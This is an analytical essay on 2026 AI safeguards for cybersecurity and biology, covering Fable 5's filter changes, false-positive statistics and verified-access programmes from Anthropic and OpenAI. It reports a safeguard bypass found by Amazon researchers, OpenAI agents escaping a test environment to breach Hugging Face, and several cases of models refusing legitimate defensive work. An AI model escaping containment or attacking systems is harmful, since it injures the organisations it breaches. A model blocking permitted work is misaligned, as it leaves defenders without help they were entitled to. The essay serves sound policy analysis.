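The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic, the method gave access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin. Anthropic tested weaker models, including some from competitors, and reported that several could find the same vulnerabilities. In the one case where Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a vulnerability, every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

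If that is right, the filter failed, but its failure did not make an attacker much more capable. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the bypass was minor, and the government had to act before anyone had finished comparing models. A method that obtains only harmless material today might also be developed into one that obtains harmful material.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. So three weeks after launch, the limits were tighter than at the start. By Anthropic's account, the extra blocks prevented little harm, since other models gave the same help. Their main benefit to programmers was the government's confidence in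 the model, without which none of them could have used it.

Part of the trouble was that nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
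- how easily someone could discover it

The answer to the first question can be enough to settle the matter. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that could find the flaw before then would have been dangerous, but one that finds it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it. This follows the principle that a block should get credit only for the harm it prevents. A limit can therefore become needless without any change in the model, once other tools can do the same thing.

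The draft lets reviewers raise the final rating above the calculated score but never lower it. That is a sensible precaution when a mistake could be disastrous, but it also makes it easier for reviewers to justify tightening a filter than leaving it alone.

### Looser filters from August to November

Anthropic then loosened the filters in three steps.

| Month in 2026 | Main change | Reported fall | Compared with |
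|---|---|---|---|
| August | Allowed more everyday questions about health and biology | About 85% of biology fallbacks | Fable 5 at launch |
| September (Fable 5.1) | Allowed searching for software vulnerabilities | About 60% of cybersecurity interventions per session in its programming tool | Fable 5's previous safeguards |
| November (Fable 5.2) | Fewer blocks in both areas | About 60% of cybersecurity blocks and 40% of biology blocks | Fable 5.1 |

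For the August update, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the biology classifier's rules with advice from experts inside and outside the company. The update helped patients with questions about laboratory results a lot. But Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

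In August, Anthropic said biology fallbacks of all kinds had fallen by 85%. In September, it said the 85% was the fall in how often the filter fired on harmless elementary biology and medical questions. The two measures could differ widely. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 biology fallbacks at launch came from elementary questions and 200 came from research. If the first group fell by 85% and the second didn't change, 320 fallbacks would remain, an overall fall of 68%.

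Anthropic also described September's 60% reduction both as fewer false positives and as fewer interventions per session. The two measures would be the same only if every intervention were a mistake. Much of the fall could have come from the new permission to look for vulnerabilities. If 40 of every 100 interventions had been on such requests, allowing them would cut interventions by 40% without making the classifier more accurate. Requests for exploits and authorised penetration tests still went to a weaker model.

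The September comparison was probably also with the stricter filter Anthropic introduced in July, so some of the improvement may only have reversed that tightening. If so, programmers who used Fable 5 in its first three days would have seen a gain smaller than 60%.

If the reported falls can be combined, cybersecurity blocks had dropped by November to about 16% of their level before September, and biology fallbacks to about 9% of their launch level. These figures are rough because Anthropic changed what it measured between announcements. It also reported about 55% fewer blocks overall for Fable 5.2. If all blocks were for cybersecurity or biology, about three-quarters of those on Fable 5.1 were for cybersecurity.

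Harmless requests still triggered the filters. Le Goff, in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, describes an independent test in which someone asked Fable 5.2 for a plan to make an application more secure and got an answer from Opus 4.8. Help Net Security reports that the filters also still blocked most biology research. Anthropic had therefore done roughly what it promised in June. Its filters caught far fewer requests that were probably harmless, but it kept most of the limits on professional work that could also help an attacker.

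Anthropic's reasons for moving so quickly are harder to tell. The work on the biology classifier suggests that it was learning to sort requests better, but it was also under pressure from customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) called the interventions a major source of criticism from developers and quoted Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of them. The fall in blocks does not show whether better sorting or customer pressure mattered more.

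### What the percentages leave out

Suppose people send Fable 5 a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 99 of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones blocks about 50,000 harmless requests. An 85% cut in wrong blocks reduces that to about 7,500. The share of blocks that stop something harmful rises from about 1 in 500 to about 1 in 77, so nearly every block is still a mistake.

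Suppose instead that the looser filter catches only 90 of the harmful requests. Wrong blocks still fall by 85%, but ten harmful requests get through instead of one. By the blocking rule given earlier, the change is worthwhile only if the harm from one harmful answer is less than the benefit of about 4,700 harmless ones. That could easily be true for help with a minor hack but not for help with a biological weapon.

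Anthropic has not given the figure needed to tell these two filters apart. In November it said the safeguards on Fable 5.2 were as robust as those on Fable 5.1, but this assurance was no more specific than the one it gave about the biology classifier in August.

Anthropic did publish some evidence at launch about harmful requests the filter missed. One outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreaks. A programme that paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. These results are fairly strong evidence that the original filter was hard to beat, but they came before Anthropic narrowed it.

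More useful figures for the filter might resemble those reported for a related system. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a monitor that has Claude assess each conversation after answering. On Fable 5, it found 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The monitor does not block anything, so these figures do not measure the filter's performance. They also compare one Anthropic system with another, so a harmful conversation that both missed would not count as a miss.

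The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the July change. Anthropic reported that the Center's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but this does not show how much the two versions differed. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organisations and automated tests from a third, and said it had found no evidence of a jailbreak in the most severe class. A filter could achieve that result and still miss a greater number of ordinary harmful requests than its predecessor did.

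Independent researchers can measure wrong blocks much more easily than missed harm. Anyone can send Fable 5 a list of harmless questions, as the researchers who tested it on rare diseases did. To measure missed harm, they would have to send dangerous requests, which could get them banned, and then judge whether the answers would help an attacker.

Sampling ordinary traffic would not solve the problem, because an auditor who read 10,000 of the requests that the looser filter in the example had allowed would have about a 90% chance of finding none of the ten harmful ones. A test set of 1,000 harmful requests would easily distinguish the two filters, since one would miss about 10 and the other about 100. An outside body would have to keep the set secret, so that Anthropic could not train its filter on it, and use it to test the filter before and after every change.

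## Verified access: looser limits for checked professionals

After three rounds of loosening, Fable 5's public filters still blocked much professional work in security and biology. Anthropic and OpenAI offer verified access for people who need to do such work, with looser limits once the company has checked them. In the 1990s, the US government similarly let approved banks use stronger encryption than other foreign customers.

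### Judging the user as well as the request

An engineer who suspects a flaw in her hospital's server might ask a model for a program that exploits it, to find out whether the flaw is real. A criminal who wants to break into the hospital's server could send the same request. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, points out that the difference is often in who gives the command, which system they control and what authority they have. A classifier that receives only the request cannot detect any of these, however well it sorts requests by topic.

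The blocking rule from earlier shows how checking users can help. Suppose a harmful answer does 199 times as much harm as a legitimate answer does good. A company should then block any request with more than a 1 in 200 chance of being harmful. If 1 in 50 people asking for exploits is an attacker, the company should block them all unless it can check who they are. If only 1 in 2,000 verified users is an attacker, it should answer the verified users. For an ability that could do ten times as much harm, the threshold drops to about 1 in 2,000, so the same check barely reduces the risk enough. This is the reasoning behind tiers, which give more access to users who supply more proof.

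A company checking applicants may turn away a real defender or admit an attacker, and an attacker can also steal a verified defender's account.

### One application, step by step

Anthropic's route for security professionals had a single level of access until October 2026. *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's guide for applicants, describes the three tiers that replaced it. In the table, a red team is a group that attacks an organisation's systems with permission, to find weaknesses.

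| Tier | Main uses it unlocks | Who can apply | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but longer in practice because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

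Suppose the hospital engineer wants Defense Access for her team. She must apply from the account the team will use, because approval doesn't carry over to the hospital's other accounts. She shows a government-issued photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and gives the hospital's legal name, address and registration number. She then describes what her team does and how they will use Claude.

She also has to confirm that staff need more than a password to log in and that the hospital replaces its API keys (the codes that let programs use the model) at least every seven days. These rules make a stolen account less useful. The rules tighten on December 15, when long-lived keys are no longer allowed.

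The hospital must let Anthropic store its traffic to check for misuse. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an early application form, excluded organisations whose contracts stopped Anthropic from storing their data. By October, organisations that were already exempt from data storage for Fable or Mythos models could keep that exemption, but a small newcomer probably doesn't have one.

If Anthropic approves the application, an administrator may still have to enable access for particular staff. The team can then analyse malware and test whether a flaw is exploitable, but needs a higher tier to develop attack tools. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage or election interference. Approval does not change the biology filters. A security firm needs separate permission for each service it sells to clients.

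Approved users are still sometimes blocked by mistake. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a message sent to one successful applicant on September 2, warns that the applicant "may occasionally encounter blocks on legitimate work". It tells the applicant to check first that the account is the approved one and that the activity is not prohibited, and then to report a suspected mistake on a form. The user therefore has to rule out a wrong account and a deliberate limit before anyone at Anthropic looks at the block.

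### OpenAI's programme, February to September

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its strongest model for cybersecurity. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI conceded that earlier restrictions had caused friction for people acting in good faith. The pilot was meant to reduce that friction for verified users. Security teams could also ask to join an invitation-only programme with more permissive models. OpenAI still prohibited stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission.

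In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The company added higher tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model that was trained to refuse less and could also help with reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without seeing its source code). OpenAI gave it first to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. A successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, followed in May as a limited preview, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

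By August, OpenAI was running a two-tier programme for verified defenders called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, without its outer cybersecurity filters. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model, for testing exploits and advanced research. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of requests for advanced work such as bypassing logins and chaining exploits together, compared with 2% for the Daybreak Blue version of Sol and 1.5% for the public version.

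Removing the outer filters therefore made almost no difference to these requests, presumably because OpenAI had also trained Sol to decline them. Defenders in the Blue tier may still notice fewer blocks on everyday work, which the test didn't cover. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* describes the 95% and 1.5% as the shares of tasks the models completed. If so, the figures measure skill as well as willingness.

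CyberScoop also quotes OpenAI's warning that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment". Misalignment means a model acts against its developer's intentions. Checking a user's identity reduces the risk of misuse but doesn't stop a model from starting an attack nobody asked for, so OpenAI says it will also closely monitor organisations in the Red tier.

While OpenAI was loosening limits for more users, it started strict again with its next, more dangerous model, GPT-6 Astra. After Astra found two unknown flaws and combined them in testing, OpenAI judged it the first of its models to reach "Critical", a level of hacking ability in its safety policy. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI said on September 1 that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features. It acknowledged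 that the limits would also stop some legitimate work to repair weaknesses. The safeguards could even interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. Thousands of defenders were already using Daybreak by then, so passing its checks did not guarantee access to the newest abilities.

### From Project Glasswing to individual applicants

Anthropic began by choosing its users instead of inviting applications. The organisations that received Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 formed a group called Project Glasswing. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that more than 40 organisations had access but that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, did not. Anthropic said it had briefed the agency.

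By October, every tier of the Cyber Verification Program included Mythos models, so an independent researcher with a paid account and a passport could apply for access. Glasswing members moved to the top tier without a new review. In six months, Anthropic had gone from selecting a few dozen organisations to publishing rules under which individuals could qualify, although those individuals got newer models with more safeguards than the top tier had.

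For biology, Anthropic set up a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, through which scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 by November. It had earlier told applicants for its rare-disease research grants that projects likely to trigger the biology filters might qualify for exemptions.

### How much a head start is worth

The main argument for early access is that defenders can fix software before attackers get a model that finds the same flaws. OpenAI gave this reason in February, when it expected many companies, including makers of open-weight models, to offer such capabilities soon. In September, it called the period before attackers get such a model a "defender's window" and said it was narrowing (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026).

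Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and programmers can fix 150 a month. If attackers get a similar model four months later, programmers will have fixed 600 flaws and 400 will remain. If they can fix only 50 a month, 800 will remain. The value of a head start therefore depends on how long attackers have to wait, how fast programmers fix flaws, and whether customers install the fixes.

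The companies' published results show more about finding flaws than about fixing them. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", including some in every major operating system and web browser. In April OpenAI said that its Codex Security tool had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes for critical and high-severity flaws. Codex Security is a separate product, so that figure doesn't measure what verified access achieved.

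OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* gives smaller figures that outsiders can check more easily. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software used by EU institutions, and fixes for all four are public. Poland's CERT Polska found six in the software of MikroTik network devices, and confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. ENISA and a partner agency also reviewed 27 software projects using models from OpenAI and others. The software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them. This is good evidence that the models help skilled defenders, but it doesn't show how many of these flaws attackers would otherwise have found first.

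Nobody knows precisely how long the window lasts. Saxe (2026) estimates in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that open-weight models are "only a few months behind" closed ones, but offers no measurement. Consistent with that estimate, the company Hugging Face used an open-weight model in July, three months after Project Glasswing began, to analyse an attack on its own systems. But analysing an attack is a different task from finding an unknown flaw in a well-protected program, so this doesn't show that open-weight models had caught up with Mythos Preview. OpenAI seems to expect a short window too, since it promised defenders $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support and aimed for them to use it within six months.

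A short window is a reason to admit defenders quickly. If the window lasts four months, an organisation that waits two weeks for Red Team Access loses about an eighth of it. But a short window also weakens the case for keeping everyone else out, because attackers will soon have the same abilities anyway.

Saxe, a security researcher, concludes that closed models should offer their full cybersecurity abilities widely, with monitoring and quick action against abuse. He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can inspect their own software before release. He also thinks attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, where specialist teams watch and block them. This last point supports his proposal less well, because it partly depends on the blocking he wants to relax. His strongest point is that skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation.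 A limit is therefore most likely to hold back less skilled attackers.

The head-start argument is weaker in biology. A programmer may be able to fix a flaw within days, but developing a vaccine and giving it to millions of people takes much longer.

### Refusals during an attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an autonomous AI system carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack code. They finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Chertoff Group's *Inside the OpenAI–Hugging Face Agentic Breach*. Running the model on their own machines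 kept stolen credentials and other sensitive evidence inside the company.

OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test, so the attacking agents had fewer restrictions than the people defending against them. The company later said its normal safeguards would probably have prevented the attack. It also added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, as SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports.

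OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding tool, had a similar experience in October. Attackers stole some of its customers' API keys, including keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google services. SBS's *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*, a South Korean report based on Axios's coverage, describes how co-creator Dax Raad's team used AI agents to respond to 48 hours of continuous attacks. The models helped at first but began refusing when the investigation reached possibly malicious code. OpenCode then got access to Daybreak Blue. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped affected customers cancel the stolen keys and settle charges for unauthorised use.

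According to SBS, the AI companies say they must restrict their strongest models to keep attackers from exploiting them. The stolen keys support part of that argument, because if they had belonged to accounts with looser limits, the thieves might have gained those looser limits too. Anthropic's rules on replacing keys address this danger. But both defending companies got verified access only after a refusal had interrupted their defence. Even Anthropic's fastest target is two days, which is as long as the attack on OpenCode lasted. Verified access helps most in an emergency if the defender has applied before it starts, and small organisations are the least likely to have done so.

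Blocks also affected people investigating devices they owned. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports one user's claim that OpenAI banned their account for cyber abuse after they used its Codex tool to reverse-engineer Samsung televisions. OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni replied that the company should not ban people simply for reverse engineering, which Codex allows. He called the blocks largely accidental and said OpenAI was fixing them. The user is the only source for the ban, but Gogineni's reply confirms that there was a wider problem.

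### Small teams, foreigners and the charge of a cartel

In November, an Estonian software engineer described a more ordinary frustration in ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). Claude found a security flaw in his product that needed a one-line fix, but its safeguards then stopped the work. He objected to having to hand over his passport, wait for approval and give up control of his data to protect his own service, with no guarantee that Anthropic would accept him. He instead used the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to confirm the flaw, fix it and check the repair.

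Anthropic says nobody needs verification to fix known flaws, so at least part of the block was probably a mistake. But he also wanted to know whether published attack code would work against his service, and Anthropic tells people to apply for verification to do that kind of work. A user like him loses little if the application takes ten minutes to fill in and two days to get an answer, but more if he has to change how his company stores data.

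His complaint about identity documents applies to both AI companies. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that a contractor, Persona, holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic can view but does not copy them, and Persona may use them only to verify identity and improve its fraud prevention. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI's programme also uses Persona. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* reports that users had criticised Persona's data-retention policies and its ties to Peter Thiel, who has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. A breach at Persona could therefore expose security professionals registered with either programme.

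The entry requirements also favour established firms. A testing company can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a flaw. Without either, it needs at least two testers with professional certificates, a year-old business registration and evidence of recent work. An independent tester can apply as an individual, but only for Defense Access.

Foreign organisations face further uncertainty. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. In an earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic said it also considers an applicant's legal environment and whether someone could force the applicant to hand over access. It was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI, by contrast, counts defence and law-enforcement organisations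 among Daybreak's users, and has given access to NATO and to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. OpenAI therefore doesn't exclude all foreigners, but this does little for an independent researcher in a country outside those alliances.

Reason called Project Glasswing "a cartel" and warned that big AI companies could use talk of safety to shut out smaller competitors. Its writer still preferred the arrangement to government rules, because companies could reverse it more easily. The worry has some basis, since Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products, belonged to Glasswing and also became OpenAI partners in August. They can use models that a new competitor may have to wait for. But the AI companies also need partners that can repair widely used software, and a list chosen for that purpose would include many of the same names.

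OpenAI replied in April that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised objective criteria and more automated checks. By September it reported 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, and it directed its subsidies towards water utilities, community banks and other defenders with little money. Small organisations can also benefit without applying, by hiring one of OpenAI's partners. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that the partner keeps control of the model. This arrangement spreads the benefits of access but makes the smaller organisation depend on a larger one.

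The US government also sets some of the limits. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the Trump administration made limits on cybersecurity abilities a condition of releasing US models. Former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos told Axios that the June export order on Anthropic's models set a precedent against defensive research with American models (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Aspen Digital argues that the government concentrated on restricting models when it should have been helping operators of critical infrastructure defend themselves.

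### Defenders who choose open-weight models

After the Hugging Face attack, over 40 companies and other organisations joined Nvidia's new Open Secure AI Alliance and promised to develop open security tools. Platformer says frustration over the refusals prompted the alliance, but regards it mainly as a lobbying effort to protect open models from regulation. *The safety penalty*, from Cisco's threat-research group Talos, advises security teams to track how often models refuse their requests and to plan for alternatives, even though Cisco has access to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes.

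Refusals are only one reason for switching models. According to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, the financial company Revolut moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%. But the security consultant Matt Brown told IBTimes UK that overcautious safeguards were pushing him to buy hardware and use other models. He used GLM 5.3 to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor on his propane tank.

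Guillaume Princen, who heads Anthropic's international business, said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation replied that both open and closed models have vulnerabilities, and that people can repair the ones they can see. Princen's point is stronger for misuse, because nobody can monitor or withdraw a model running on an attacker's computer. A defender who switches to an open-weight model avoids having legitimate work blocked by mistake and keeps her data on her own systems. But Anthropic and OpenAI then lose her reports of mistaken blocks, which they need to improve their filters.
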